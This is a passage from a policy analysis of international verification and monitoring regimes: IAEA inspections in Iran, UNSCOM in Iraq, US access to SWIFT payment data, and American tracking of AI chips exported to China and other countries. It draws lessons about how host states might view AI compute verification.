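Iran repeated its accusation in November 2026. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi had become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) adds that the IAEA did not immediately respond.

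Grossi gave a more general answer in a letter a week later. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran had asked him to protect information about its facilities and scientists. He replied that the agency would strictly protect confidential information and keep sending factual reports to its Board, according to Al-Manar's *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées entre Téhéran et Grossi* (2026). Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, but its account of Iran's position matches passages of the IAEA's report that Israeli media quoted.

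Those two promises are hard to keep at the same time. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board, so it receives the agency's reports without spying. In November 2025 the Board asked for details of the location, quantity and chemical form of Iran's enriched uranium, and of its stock of centrifuges. The Board needs this information to know whether Iran is diverting material to a bomb, but it would also be useful to an air force choosing targets.

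The United States and Israel probably didn't need inspectors to find the main nuclear sites they bombed in June 2025, because Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been publicly known for years. Iran has more reason to worry that inspectors could reveal the location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and still doesn't know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Telling the agency risks revealing the location to the governments that bombed Iran's other plants, but unless Iran does so, nobody outside the country can tell whether the plant contains enriched uranium.

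Iran could be refusing because it fears attack or espionage, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating, though a government hiding material for a bomb would refuse too. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material, but it does not claim that Iran has diverted any.

### The position in late 2026

By November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months. In the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

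Iran has set several conditions for letting inspectors return to the damaged sites. In August it wanted a special procedure for inspecting nuclear facilities in wartime. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister said the war must first end permanently and Iran's other terms must be met. Two weeks later Eslami said the agency couldn't demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

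These changing conditions suggest that Iran is partly bargaining. It has tied the inspectors' return to demands on the United States that a different inspectorate could not meet. But some of its fear is probably sincere. President Trump threatened in November to strike more nuclear sites, and Israel's attacks in 2025 had killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

Iran's critics argue that openness would protect it. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". This argument is less persuasive because the IAEA was carrying out inspections in Iran when the bombing started. But Iran was not fully open then, and its stock of uranium enriched to 60% was a large part of why other countries were worried.

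Iran still accepts inspectors at Bushehr, which suggests that it doesn't reject all verification. But Bushehr is a weak test because the plant, which Russia built and supplies with fuel, holds fewer secrets than an enrichment site. A better test would be to offer Iran equally capable inspectors who would keep sensitive details from Washington, but Iran has received no such offer.

### How misuse in one place affects inspections elsewhere

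When Gellman asked whether spying through UNSCOM would harm arms control elsewhere, the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, would not confirm that any spying had occurred. He added that Iraq was "a unique case in history" because other countries accepted inspections voluntarily. The distinction was legally reasonable, but other governments could still judge for themselves what the United States might do with inspectors' access.

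Iran may have become suspicious of the UN inspectors in Iraq early on. According to Gellman's sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the message and asked the US National Security Agency about it in May 1997, nearly two years before the public learned of the hidden antennas. There is no evidence that this episode explains Iran's behaviour today, and the bombing gave Iran a much more immediate reason for distrust. But the episode makes Iranian suspicion of international inspectors harder to dismiss as pure invention.

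A proven case of spying also makes later accusations more believable, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. Suppose an undecided government thinks there is a 2% chance that an inspectorate is spying for a powerful member. It expects a host state to complain of spying 90% of the time if the charge is true and 30% if it is false. A complaint would raise its estimate to about 6%. If the UNSCOM case had already raised its estimate to 20%, the same complaint would raise it to about 43%. An innocent inspectorate would lose much of its credibility because of another's spying, and a cheating host state would have a more convincing excuse.

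The head of an inspectorate can't easily repair this damage by denying the charge. Butler and Ekeus may have been honest, but if Gellman's sources were right, the United States deliberately kept them uninformed. Grossi's promise to protect Iran's information is likewise evidence of the IAEA's policy, but he can't promise that no government has recruited one of his staff or broken into the agency's computers. An outside audit of who has handled the data would be more convincing than his word, provided the host state could trust the auditors.

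People also remember such cases differently. In 2002 the media watchdog FAIR noted that the Boston Globe had described spying by inspectors as an Iraqi allegation, although the Globe had helped break the story three years earlier. Americans who think UNSCOM was the victim of Iraqi propaganda may not understand why other governments want more than an assurance from Washington.

Soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, North Korea's government raised an objection unrelated to spying. It said the war showed that disarmament through inspections did not prevent an attack. North Korea had its own reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, so the statement doesn't prove that the invasion changed its policy. But better protection for inspectors' data would not answer that objection. A host state would also need some assurance that the lead state would not attack it after the checks were complete.

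The camera relays are probably the closest precedent for verifying AI compute. Iraq had agreed to a device with a legitimate monitoring function, and American engineers added a second function without telling the UN. Ekeus thought Iraq's physical access to the relays made this impossible. If Gellman's report is correct, Ekeus was wrong, and Iraqi technicians failed to find antennas in equipment they could take apart by hand. A hidden function in an AI chip or its firmware could be far harder to find, so a host state would have good reason to ask for more than permission to inspect the hardware.

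## SWIFT: American monitoring of European payment records

American agencies hid antennas in UN equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders, but the US Treasury could read European payment records just by sending legal orders to SWIFT, the company that carried the records. Most of the countries affected by the SWIFT monitoring were American allies, so their reaction is a better guide than Iraq's to how friendly governments might respond to American monitoring of AI chips.

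### How the Treasury got the records

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative owned by the banks that use it. It carries the messages in which one bank tells another to make a payment. A message can include the names, addresses and account numbers of the payer and the recipient. By 2015 SWIFT linked more than 11,000 institutions and carried over 32 million messages a day.

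Until the end of 2009, SWIFT stored its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so a payment from Madrid to Milan left a record in both places. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving SWIFT with legally binding orders for records on the American server, under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT complied after negotiating some limits on the Treasury's access, according to Privacy International's *Europe's Privacy Commissioners rule against SWIFT* (2006).

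The central banks that oversee SWIFT, including the European Central Bank, learned of the orders in 2002 but kept them confidential. Most European governments, and the public, found out only when American newspapers described the programme in June 2006.

### Europe demands a say

That September the Belgian privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law. According to Osborne Clarke's *Swift Belgium/US data transfer case rumbles on*, the commission accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate interest, but thought that people's rights could outweigh a government's subpoena if the arrangement lacked adequate guarantees. In November the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory group of national data-protection authorities, also found against SWIFT and held the banks partly responsible in its *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006).

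SWIFT objected strongly in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security*, complaining that the group had turned down its repeated requests for a meeting. It also argued that the American orders were mandatory and that it had obtained unusual protections for the data. SWIFT could not refuse the Treasury without breaking American law, but in the regulators' view, complying broke European law.

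In 2007 the Treasury published promises about how it would handle the data. The European Commission appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check whether the Treasury was keeping them. He reported twice that it was, but Europe still had no power to stop a search.

Europe gained more bargaining power when SWIFT changed where it stored its messages. From January 2010, SWIFT used a new operating centre in Switzerland and no longer kept a full copy of the messages in the United States. The European Commission (2010) acknowledged that, without an international agreement, the US Treasury could no longer get much of the data it had been receiving.

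EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to block it. Parliament blocked the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA* attributes the vote to concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. Out-Law News reported that Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the Dutch member who led Parliament's work on the agreement, said EU governments had not been "tough enough on data protection".

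Members also resented their own governments for signing the deal a day before Parliament got its new powers, and this probably motivated them alongside distrust of Washington. In a statement published by Greens/EFA, Jean Lambert, a British Green, said that Parliament would not accept "being treated as a junior partner".

Parliament approved a revised agreement on 8 July 2010 by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions. Support had risen from about a third of those taking part to 80% in five months. EDRi, a digital-rights network, complained in *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament* (2010) that Parliament had abandoned its February position on privacy. Supporters replied that the United States had made important concessions.

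### The safeguards step by step

Under the new *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010), the Treasury still begins by serving SWIFT with an order under American law. The Treasury must specify the types of data it wants, explain why it needs them and ask for as little as possible. It may not ask for data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the European system for ordinary euro transfers.

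The Treasury sends a copy of the order to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks it against these requirements. SWIFT hands over data stored in the EU only after Europol confirms that the order complies. Europol never sees the payment data itself.

The Treasury then holds a large store of messages, most of them unrelated to terrorism. It must keep them separate from its other databases and may not mine them for suspicious patterns. Before searching for a person or organisation, an analyst must have evidence of a link to terrorism and record it.

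Independent overseers in Washington can review each search as it happens, ask for more justification and block the search. SWIFT appoints some of them and the European Commission appoints another. The United States has to agree to the Commission's choice and give that person a security clearance. The European Parliament had also wanted a say, and in its *EU/USA Agreement* (2010) it asked the Commission to propose three candidates.

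The Treasury must delete messages within five years if no search has extracted them. It can keep extracted information for as long as a specific investigation or prosecution needs it. It can share that information only for counter-terrorism, and it normally needs an EU country's consent before passing details of that country's citizens or residents to a government outside the EU.

European and American officials regularly review the arrangement together. Either side can end it with six months' notice, or suspend it immediately if the other breaks the rules.

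Under the agreement's "reciprocity" provisions, the Treasury shares leads with European police and runs searches for them, but Europeans don't get a database of American payments to search. The United States also promised to help if the EU decided to build its own tracking system, but in 2013 the Commission decided against building one.

### Whether the safeguards worked

Europol's check was weak at first. In November 2010 its data-protection supervisors inspected the earliest requests, all of which Europol had approved, and found them too abstract for Europol to judge properly. Treasury officials had given some of the missing explanation orally, so the supervisors could not examine it.

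The paperwork later improved. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021, Europol verified 33 requests in about two days each and no longer had to ask for extra information. The Treasury had also requested fewer message types after its own evaluation found that two produced few useful leads.

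Europol verifies the American requests, but it also benefits from them. It receives almost half the leads from the programme and uses them in its own counter-terrorism work, so it has a reason not to obstruct the supply. The Commission wants Europol to keep verification separate from its work with the Americans on terrorist threats, but the same agency is responsible for both.

The overseers checked all 29,807 searches in those three years, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. That low rate, about one blocked search in 260, could mean that analysts were careful because they knew someone was checking, or that the overseers were lenient. The Treasury did not pass on any results until the overseers had finished checking them.

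The European reviewers also examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found no violations. This is only modestly reassuring, because if 5% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing no violations. The Treasury withheld some details of the sample, which were classified.

In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept a copy of some data past the five-year storage limit, even though auditors had watched the copying. It reported the mistake, and the auditors saw the copy deleted a week later. Analysts had not been able to search the copy.

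The other problem was in the rules, which exempted "extracted" messages from the five-year limit. Analysts opened many messages for only a few seconds, but the Treasury still counted these as extracted. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete them, although it was working on a technical fix.

The review depended on American cooperation. Its European members signed non-disclosure agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and could read some documents only at the Treasury. American officials read the report before publication to identify anything secret. The Treasury refused to publish how many messages it received, because it thought the number might help terrorists work out which payments to avoid. The reviewers said that secrecy had not hampered them and that the report included every issue they identified. Other Europeans had to trust them on this, but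 they were at least trusting European officials, two of whom represented data-protection authorities.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also examined the programme and concluded in 2020 that it protected privacy appropriately. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the board's Democratic members to resign, according to The Record's *European lawmaker says EU is committed to continuing data transfers to US* (2025). This suggests that foreign governments shouldn't rely too heavily on oversight that the lead state can weaken on its own, though it doesn't invalidate the board's earlier findings.

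### Snowden and a possible second route to the data

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a large collection of its documents. News reports based on them alleged that the NSA had secretly gained access to SWIFT's network. If this was true, the NSA could bypass the agreement's safeguards, because the overseers could see only the Treasury's searches.

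That October, Parliament voted 280 to 254, with 30 abstentions, to call for the EU to suspend the agreement, but the vote was not binding. Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government* reported that the Commission kept the agreement after receiving American assurances, and published an evaluation crediting the programme with helping to uncover terrorist plots.

European police were not put off either. The table shows how many searches EU countries and agencies asked the Treasury to run, with monthly averages calculated from the Commission's figures.

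| Date of review | Months covered | European requests | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| October 2012 | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| April 2014 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| March 2016 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
| January 2019 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| March 2022 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

Requests dipped slightly around the time of the leaks and then doubled, which suggests that security agencies were willing to use an American system whatever they thought of the NSA. The increase doesn't prove that trust had recovered, because terrorist attacks in Europe from 2015 onwards probably explain much of it.

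The leaks had more lasting effects elsewhere. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, partly because of concerns about surveillance. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement that had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. European and American officials then negotiated a third version to keep the transfers going.

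### From watching payments to blocking them

SWIFT also became a means of enforcing sanctions. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks on the EU's orders, after pressure from the US Congress, and it reconnected most of them in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. In 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions. The EU opposed this and forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. In 2022 the EU, in agreement with Washington, ordered SWIFT to disconnect several Russian banks, and it did.

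None of these cut-offs depended on the Treasury's access to payment records. The 2010 agreement restricts what the Treasury can do with SWIFT's data (the "panopticon," in Farrell and Newman's terms), but the Iranian case of 2018 shows that it does not restrict the pressure Washington can put on SWIFT to cut banks off (the "chokepoint").

### What the allies were willing to accept

Europe objected mainly to the programme's secrecy and lack of outside control. Even the Belgian regulators who found against SWIFT accepted the purpose of the monitoring. The revised agreement left the Treasury in charge of the database and the searches, yet four-fifths of those taking part in Parliament's vote supported it. This suggests that an ally may accept American monitoring without an international verifier if it can see what the Americans are doing and stop some of it.

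But the EU got useful intelligence in return, about a threat it shared with the United States. It also had bargaining power once SWIFT had moved the data. A smaller country, or one that Washington was monitoring as a rival, might get much weaker safeguards and have less reason to accept them.

European governments are still bargaining in much the same way. In 2026 they were negotiating American access to fingerprints and other biometric records, which the United States had made a condition of visa-free travel. In return, the EU wanted limits on bulk collection, human oversight of automated decisions and access to American databases, according to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*. Critics doubt that these talks amount to real consent. In Computer Weekly's *Europe and US negotiate deal to share citizens' biometric data*, Sophie in 't Veld,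 a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, accused European leaders of talking about digital independence while they "happily give away our most sensitive data".

### Monitoring chips through their manufacturer

The EU and the United States stated in their 2010 agreement that it set no precedent for transfers of "any other form of data". Monitoring AI chips through their manufacturer would still raise similar questions. If Nvidia tracked the chips it exported, it would hold records about customers in many countries while remaining subject to American orders. The Treasury used SWIFT's records for almost five years before the public found out, so a host state could reasonably ask whether Nvidia would be allowed to tell it about such an order.

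A host state would have less influence over Nvidia, an American company, than Europe had over SWIFT. SWIFT was a Belgian company that European regulators could investigate, and it could move its data out of the United States. A host state could insist on running the servers that check chip locations and keeping the results at home, but it would still need the manufacturer to vouch for the chips' keys. Storing workload records locally might not be enough if an American cloud company controlled them, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts require such companies to produce customers' data stored abroad.

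Chip monitoring does have one advantage over SWIFT, which is that it doesn't require a detailed history of where every chip has been. Banks can't make payments without sending detailed messages, so SWIFT's records were bound to exist. If a chip reported only whether it was inside a permitted area, an intelligence agency would have much less to demand later.

If BIS needed more detailed records, it could copy the Treasury's arrangement and let host-state officials watch its searches and block improper ones. This would help prevent misuse of the records BIS admitted to holding, but it would not reveal a hidden function in the firmware or a second route into the data, such as the one the NSA allegedly used. Host states would also need a reason to take part. European police received tens of thousands of leads from the Treasury, but a country that let BIS track its chips might get only permission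 to keep buying them.

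## China and the tracking of Nvidia chips

The US Congress is close to passing a law that would make companies check where their AI chips end up after export, mainly to keep them out of China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American plans for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip. China has since let in far fewer Nvidia chips than the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. Fear of American tracking or sabotage may be part of the reason, but China also had strong economic reasons to buy less.

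### What the Chip Security Act would require

In May 2025, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga proposed the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025). His original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have had to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place, reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department would also have studied further measures, including workload checks and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase broad enough to cover shutting down a smuggled chip remotely.

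The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in a version dated 15 July 2025, drops both of those studies. It also adds a clause about kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill.

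| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress within 210 days |
| Acceptable methods | Location verification, with no method specified | Site audits, certified inventories, timed signals or other ways to confirm location | Much the same list, but the aim is to show that nobody has illegally diverted the chip |
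| Study of workload checks and of changing what a smuggled chip can do | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | The Act doesn't direct the department to require them | The same |
| Stronger measures later | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | The department may require them |

The Act's clause on kill switches doesn't forbid the Commerce Department to require them. It only clarifies that the Act itself doesn't tell the department to do so, and the June text leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. The department could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so the ideas that the drafters removed in 2025 could return.

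Under the June text, the department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company could simply attest that it still controlled its chips abroad. A foreign company could do this only if the department considered it reliable; otherwise, its chips would need inspections, timed signals or some other check. BIS could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip, and could demand this information from anyone who designed, sold, moved or guarded the chip. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

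The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. Ten people can't inspect many data centres, so BIS would depend heavily on what companies told it. The inspections might not catch much either. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that the committee's version requires only "periodic" audits. If the owner of a data centre knows when the auditors are coming, it can bring chips back before they are counted.

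Congress became keener on the Act in November 2026. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

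On 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that negotiators had changed it very little. They had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it, so the Act is not law. However, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

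### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted sales of the company's better chips in 2023. Washington blocked the H20 too in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (2025) cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, so Nvidia evidently expected demand from Chinese customers.

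On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that Nvidia's chips had recently been "exposed for having serious security issues" and that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting evidence.

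The claim about American lawmakers was accurate. The May bill also asked officials to study ways of changing what smuggled chips could do, so the regulator had some reason to mention shutdown. The bill's drafters had removed that study from their draft by the time of the summons, but the regulator may not have known.

The other two claims were much weaker. The regulator didn't name the experts, and a company can know how to build a feature without putting it in a particular product. The statement also didn't identify a flaw in the H20 or describe a test that had found one. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*).

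### What the chips can do

The regulator seems to have been right that tracking was feasible. A chip that can already sign messages with a secret key needs only suitable software to answer a location check, and the June 2026 text of the Act says it doesn't require hardware changes. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing.

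At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of chips for US government audits. Some of Nvidia's foreign customers may therefore have to accept tracking even if the Act fails.

None of this shows that the H20 was secretly reporting its location in 2025. A location check has to send messages in and out of the data centre over a network that the Chinese operator controls. The operator could look for unexplained messages, or stop the check by disconnecting the chips from the internet. A hidden signal would have to look like ordinary traffic, such as a request for a software update.

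Disconnecting the chips would also block a remote shutdown command. A chip that needed regular approval from a server would still stop working, but that requirement would be very difficult to keep secret, because chips would fail for every customer who kept them offline long enough. A secret shutdown would more likely depend on a remote command, or on a firmware update that added the feature after the sale.

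No public evidence shows that the H20 contained hidden tracking or a remote shutdown, or that the US government has used either against an Nvidia chip in China. This counts somewhat against the accusation, since proof of an American backdoor would have embarrassed Washington and helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. But it isn't conclusive, because a government that found a backdoor might stay silent to avoid revealing how it did so.

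### What China bought afterwards

Around the time of the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. People familiar with the notices told Bloomberg that the advice was strongest for government and national-security work (*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions, which a BIS rule set in January 2026. Exports to China could not exceed half the number of the same chips that American customers bought for use in the United States, and could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. An independent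 laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the country on their way to China.

The laboratory tests were meant to protect the United States, and they required chips made in Taiwan to be sent there before going on to China. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the chips on the way, but the detour might worry a Chinese buyer and was unlikely to reassure a government that already suspected a backdoor.

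Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

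In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. This was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. The halt came days after Huang resigned over the scandal, so it may have had more to do with American politics than with Chinese demand.

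### Fear, protection or bargaining

If Beijing feared surveillance or sabotage, it should have been strictest about the most sensitive uses. The notices of August 2025 fit this, because they discouraged the use of Nvidia chips in government and security work in particular. Internet companies could still buy some H200s, which is consistent with a fear of shutdown. A shutdown of 10,000 chips would hurt a company like Alibaba far less than losing most of its computing power, so a government worried about shutdown could accept a small number of American chips while preventing Chinese companies from depending on them.

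The timing is harder to interpret. The summons came 11 weeks after Huizenga introduced his bill, which seems slow if the bill had alarmed Beijing. But the United States blocked H20 sales for most of that time, so Beijing had no new shipments to worry about until July. It could have complained earlier about the H20s already in China, although a regulator that wanted to influence buyers would naturally act when sales were about to resume.

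A government protecting its own chipmakers would also have acted then, and that motive explains the later purchases better. Such a government would limit American chips whether or not they had tracking, and would tighten the limits as Chinese production grew. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes the Act. These figures don't measure computing power, since one Huawei chip may do much less work than one H200. But they suggest that Beijing had a growing industry to protect and less need for imports.

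Protection can also have a security motive. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again within about three months. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling China its more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. Beijing could conclude that American chips were an unreliable foundation for its AI industry even if it didn't believe they contained a kill switch, because Washington could openly cut off future supplies and had already done so. That concern about supply was well founded, but secret American control over chips already sold remained unproven.

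Bargaining might explain the date of the summons. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) pointed out that it came days after American and Chinese officials met for trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington allowed the H20 again. A public accusation against one of America's most valuable companies could have been useful in those talks. But if Beijing had mainly been holding out for better chips, it would probably have taken more H200s when Washington offered them. It might have been holding out for Blackwell chips or better conditions, but that would mean it left 600,000 H200s at the border as a bargaining tactic while companies such as ByteDance went without them.

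Beijing's public objections have varied. In July 2026, when senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This change is only weak evidence that the earlier talk of backdoors was insincere, because one of the other bills would pressure American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, which made supply chains an obvious complaint to raise about the package.

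China's wish to protect its own chipmakers and secure its supply explains most of what it did after the summons. Fear of surveillance or sabotage probably contributed, especially to the advice about government use, but the dispute is poor evidence of how China would respond to compute verification. No American law required location checks on the H20 or the H200, and China limited its purchases anyway. Dropping the Chip Security Act might have removed one of Beijing's arguments without increasing chip sales much. No one offered China the same chips with checks run by another party, which would have helped show whether it objected to the verifier.

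### Whether China could trust a limited check

Supporters of location checks can reply that a chip need only tell a server in a permitted country whether it is in that country. The operator could route all the chip's messages through a gateway that allowed only short replies to that server. The check would then reveal nothing about the data on the chip, and the chip would have no other connection that a spy could use.

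This is a good answer to the claim that location checks must involve surveillance, but it doesn't help much if the host state suspects the chip's maker of lying about what the chip does. The location check itself could carry a hidden command. Suppose the verifier sends a 128-bit random number, and one secret value tells the chip to shut down. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a laboratory that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. Chinese engineers could run the check millions of times without seeing anything suspicious.

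The host state could prevent this trick by helping to choose the number, so that the verifier couldn't control its value. But that wouldn't prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere. Nvidia could let Chinese experts read the source code of its firmware, but they would still need proof that the chips in their data centres ran the same code, and attestation would again depend on Nvidia's keys. Engineers could also take some chips apart and compare the circuits with the design, but that would be slow and expensive, destroy the chips, and reveal little about the ones they hadn't opened.

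Beijing would have a similar problem with the kill-switch clause, even if Washington strengthened it into a ban, because Chinese officials can't easily check whether an American intelligence agency has obeyed it. The tracking mechanism could also change after they had approved it. The June text lets the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms within two years of finishing its assessment, and each firmware update would need a new examination.

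## The 2026 American chip rule in Southeast Asia and Brazil

China could turn down Nvidia chips partly because Huawei makes an alternative. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil depend much more on American suppliers, and since November 2026 most companies there have needed an American licence to buy advanced AI chips. Officials in Singapore and Malaysia quickly promised to cooperate. The rule gives them strong reasons to do so whether or not they trust the United States to monitor chips.

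### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists 18 countries, including Japan, Britain and Germany, in the top group, which had the easiest access. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse licences. Every other country got a fixed allocation of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, although approved data-centre companies could buy more if they met American security conditions.

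The middle group contained all five countries that now need licences, as well as 17 of the EU's 27 members. The European Commission objected to the limits on those members' access to chips, not to checks on the chips. It argued that selling chips freely to the whole EU was in America's own security interest.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. For the next 18 months, companies in the five countries could generally buy AI chips without a licence, unless they had a Chinese parent.

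### What the new rule requires

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The rule's two main controls are meant to stop this and to stop smuggling through countries where BIS saw a higher risk.

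| | Licence for five countries | Control on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Any country outside the United States |
| What needs a licence | Sending advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to one of these countries or transferring them within it | Supplying chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP |
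| American-owned companies | Exempt, if the supplier reports to BIS every month | Not exempt |
| Other exemptions | A few narrow ones, including one for chip manufacturing | Computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it to BIS |

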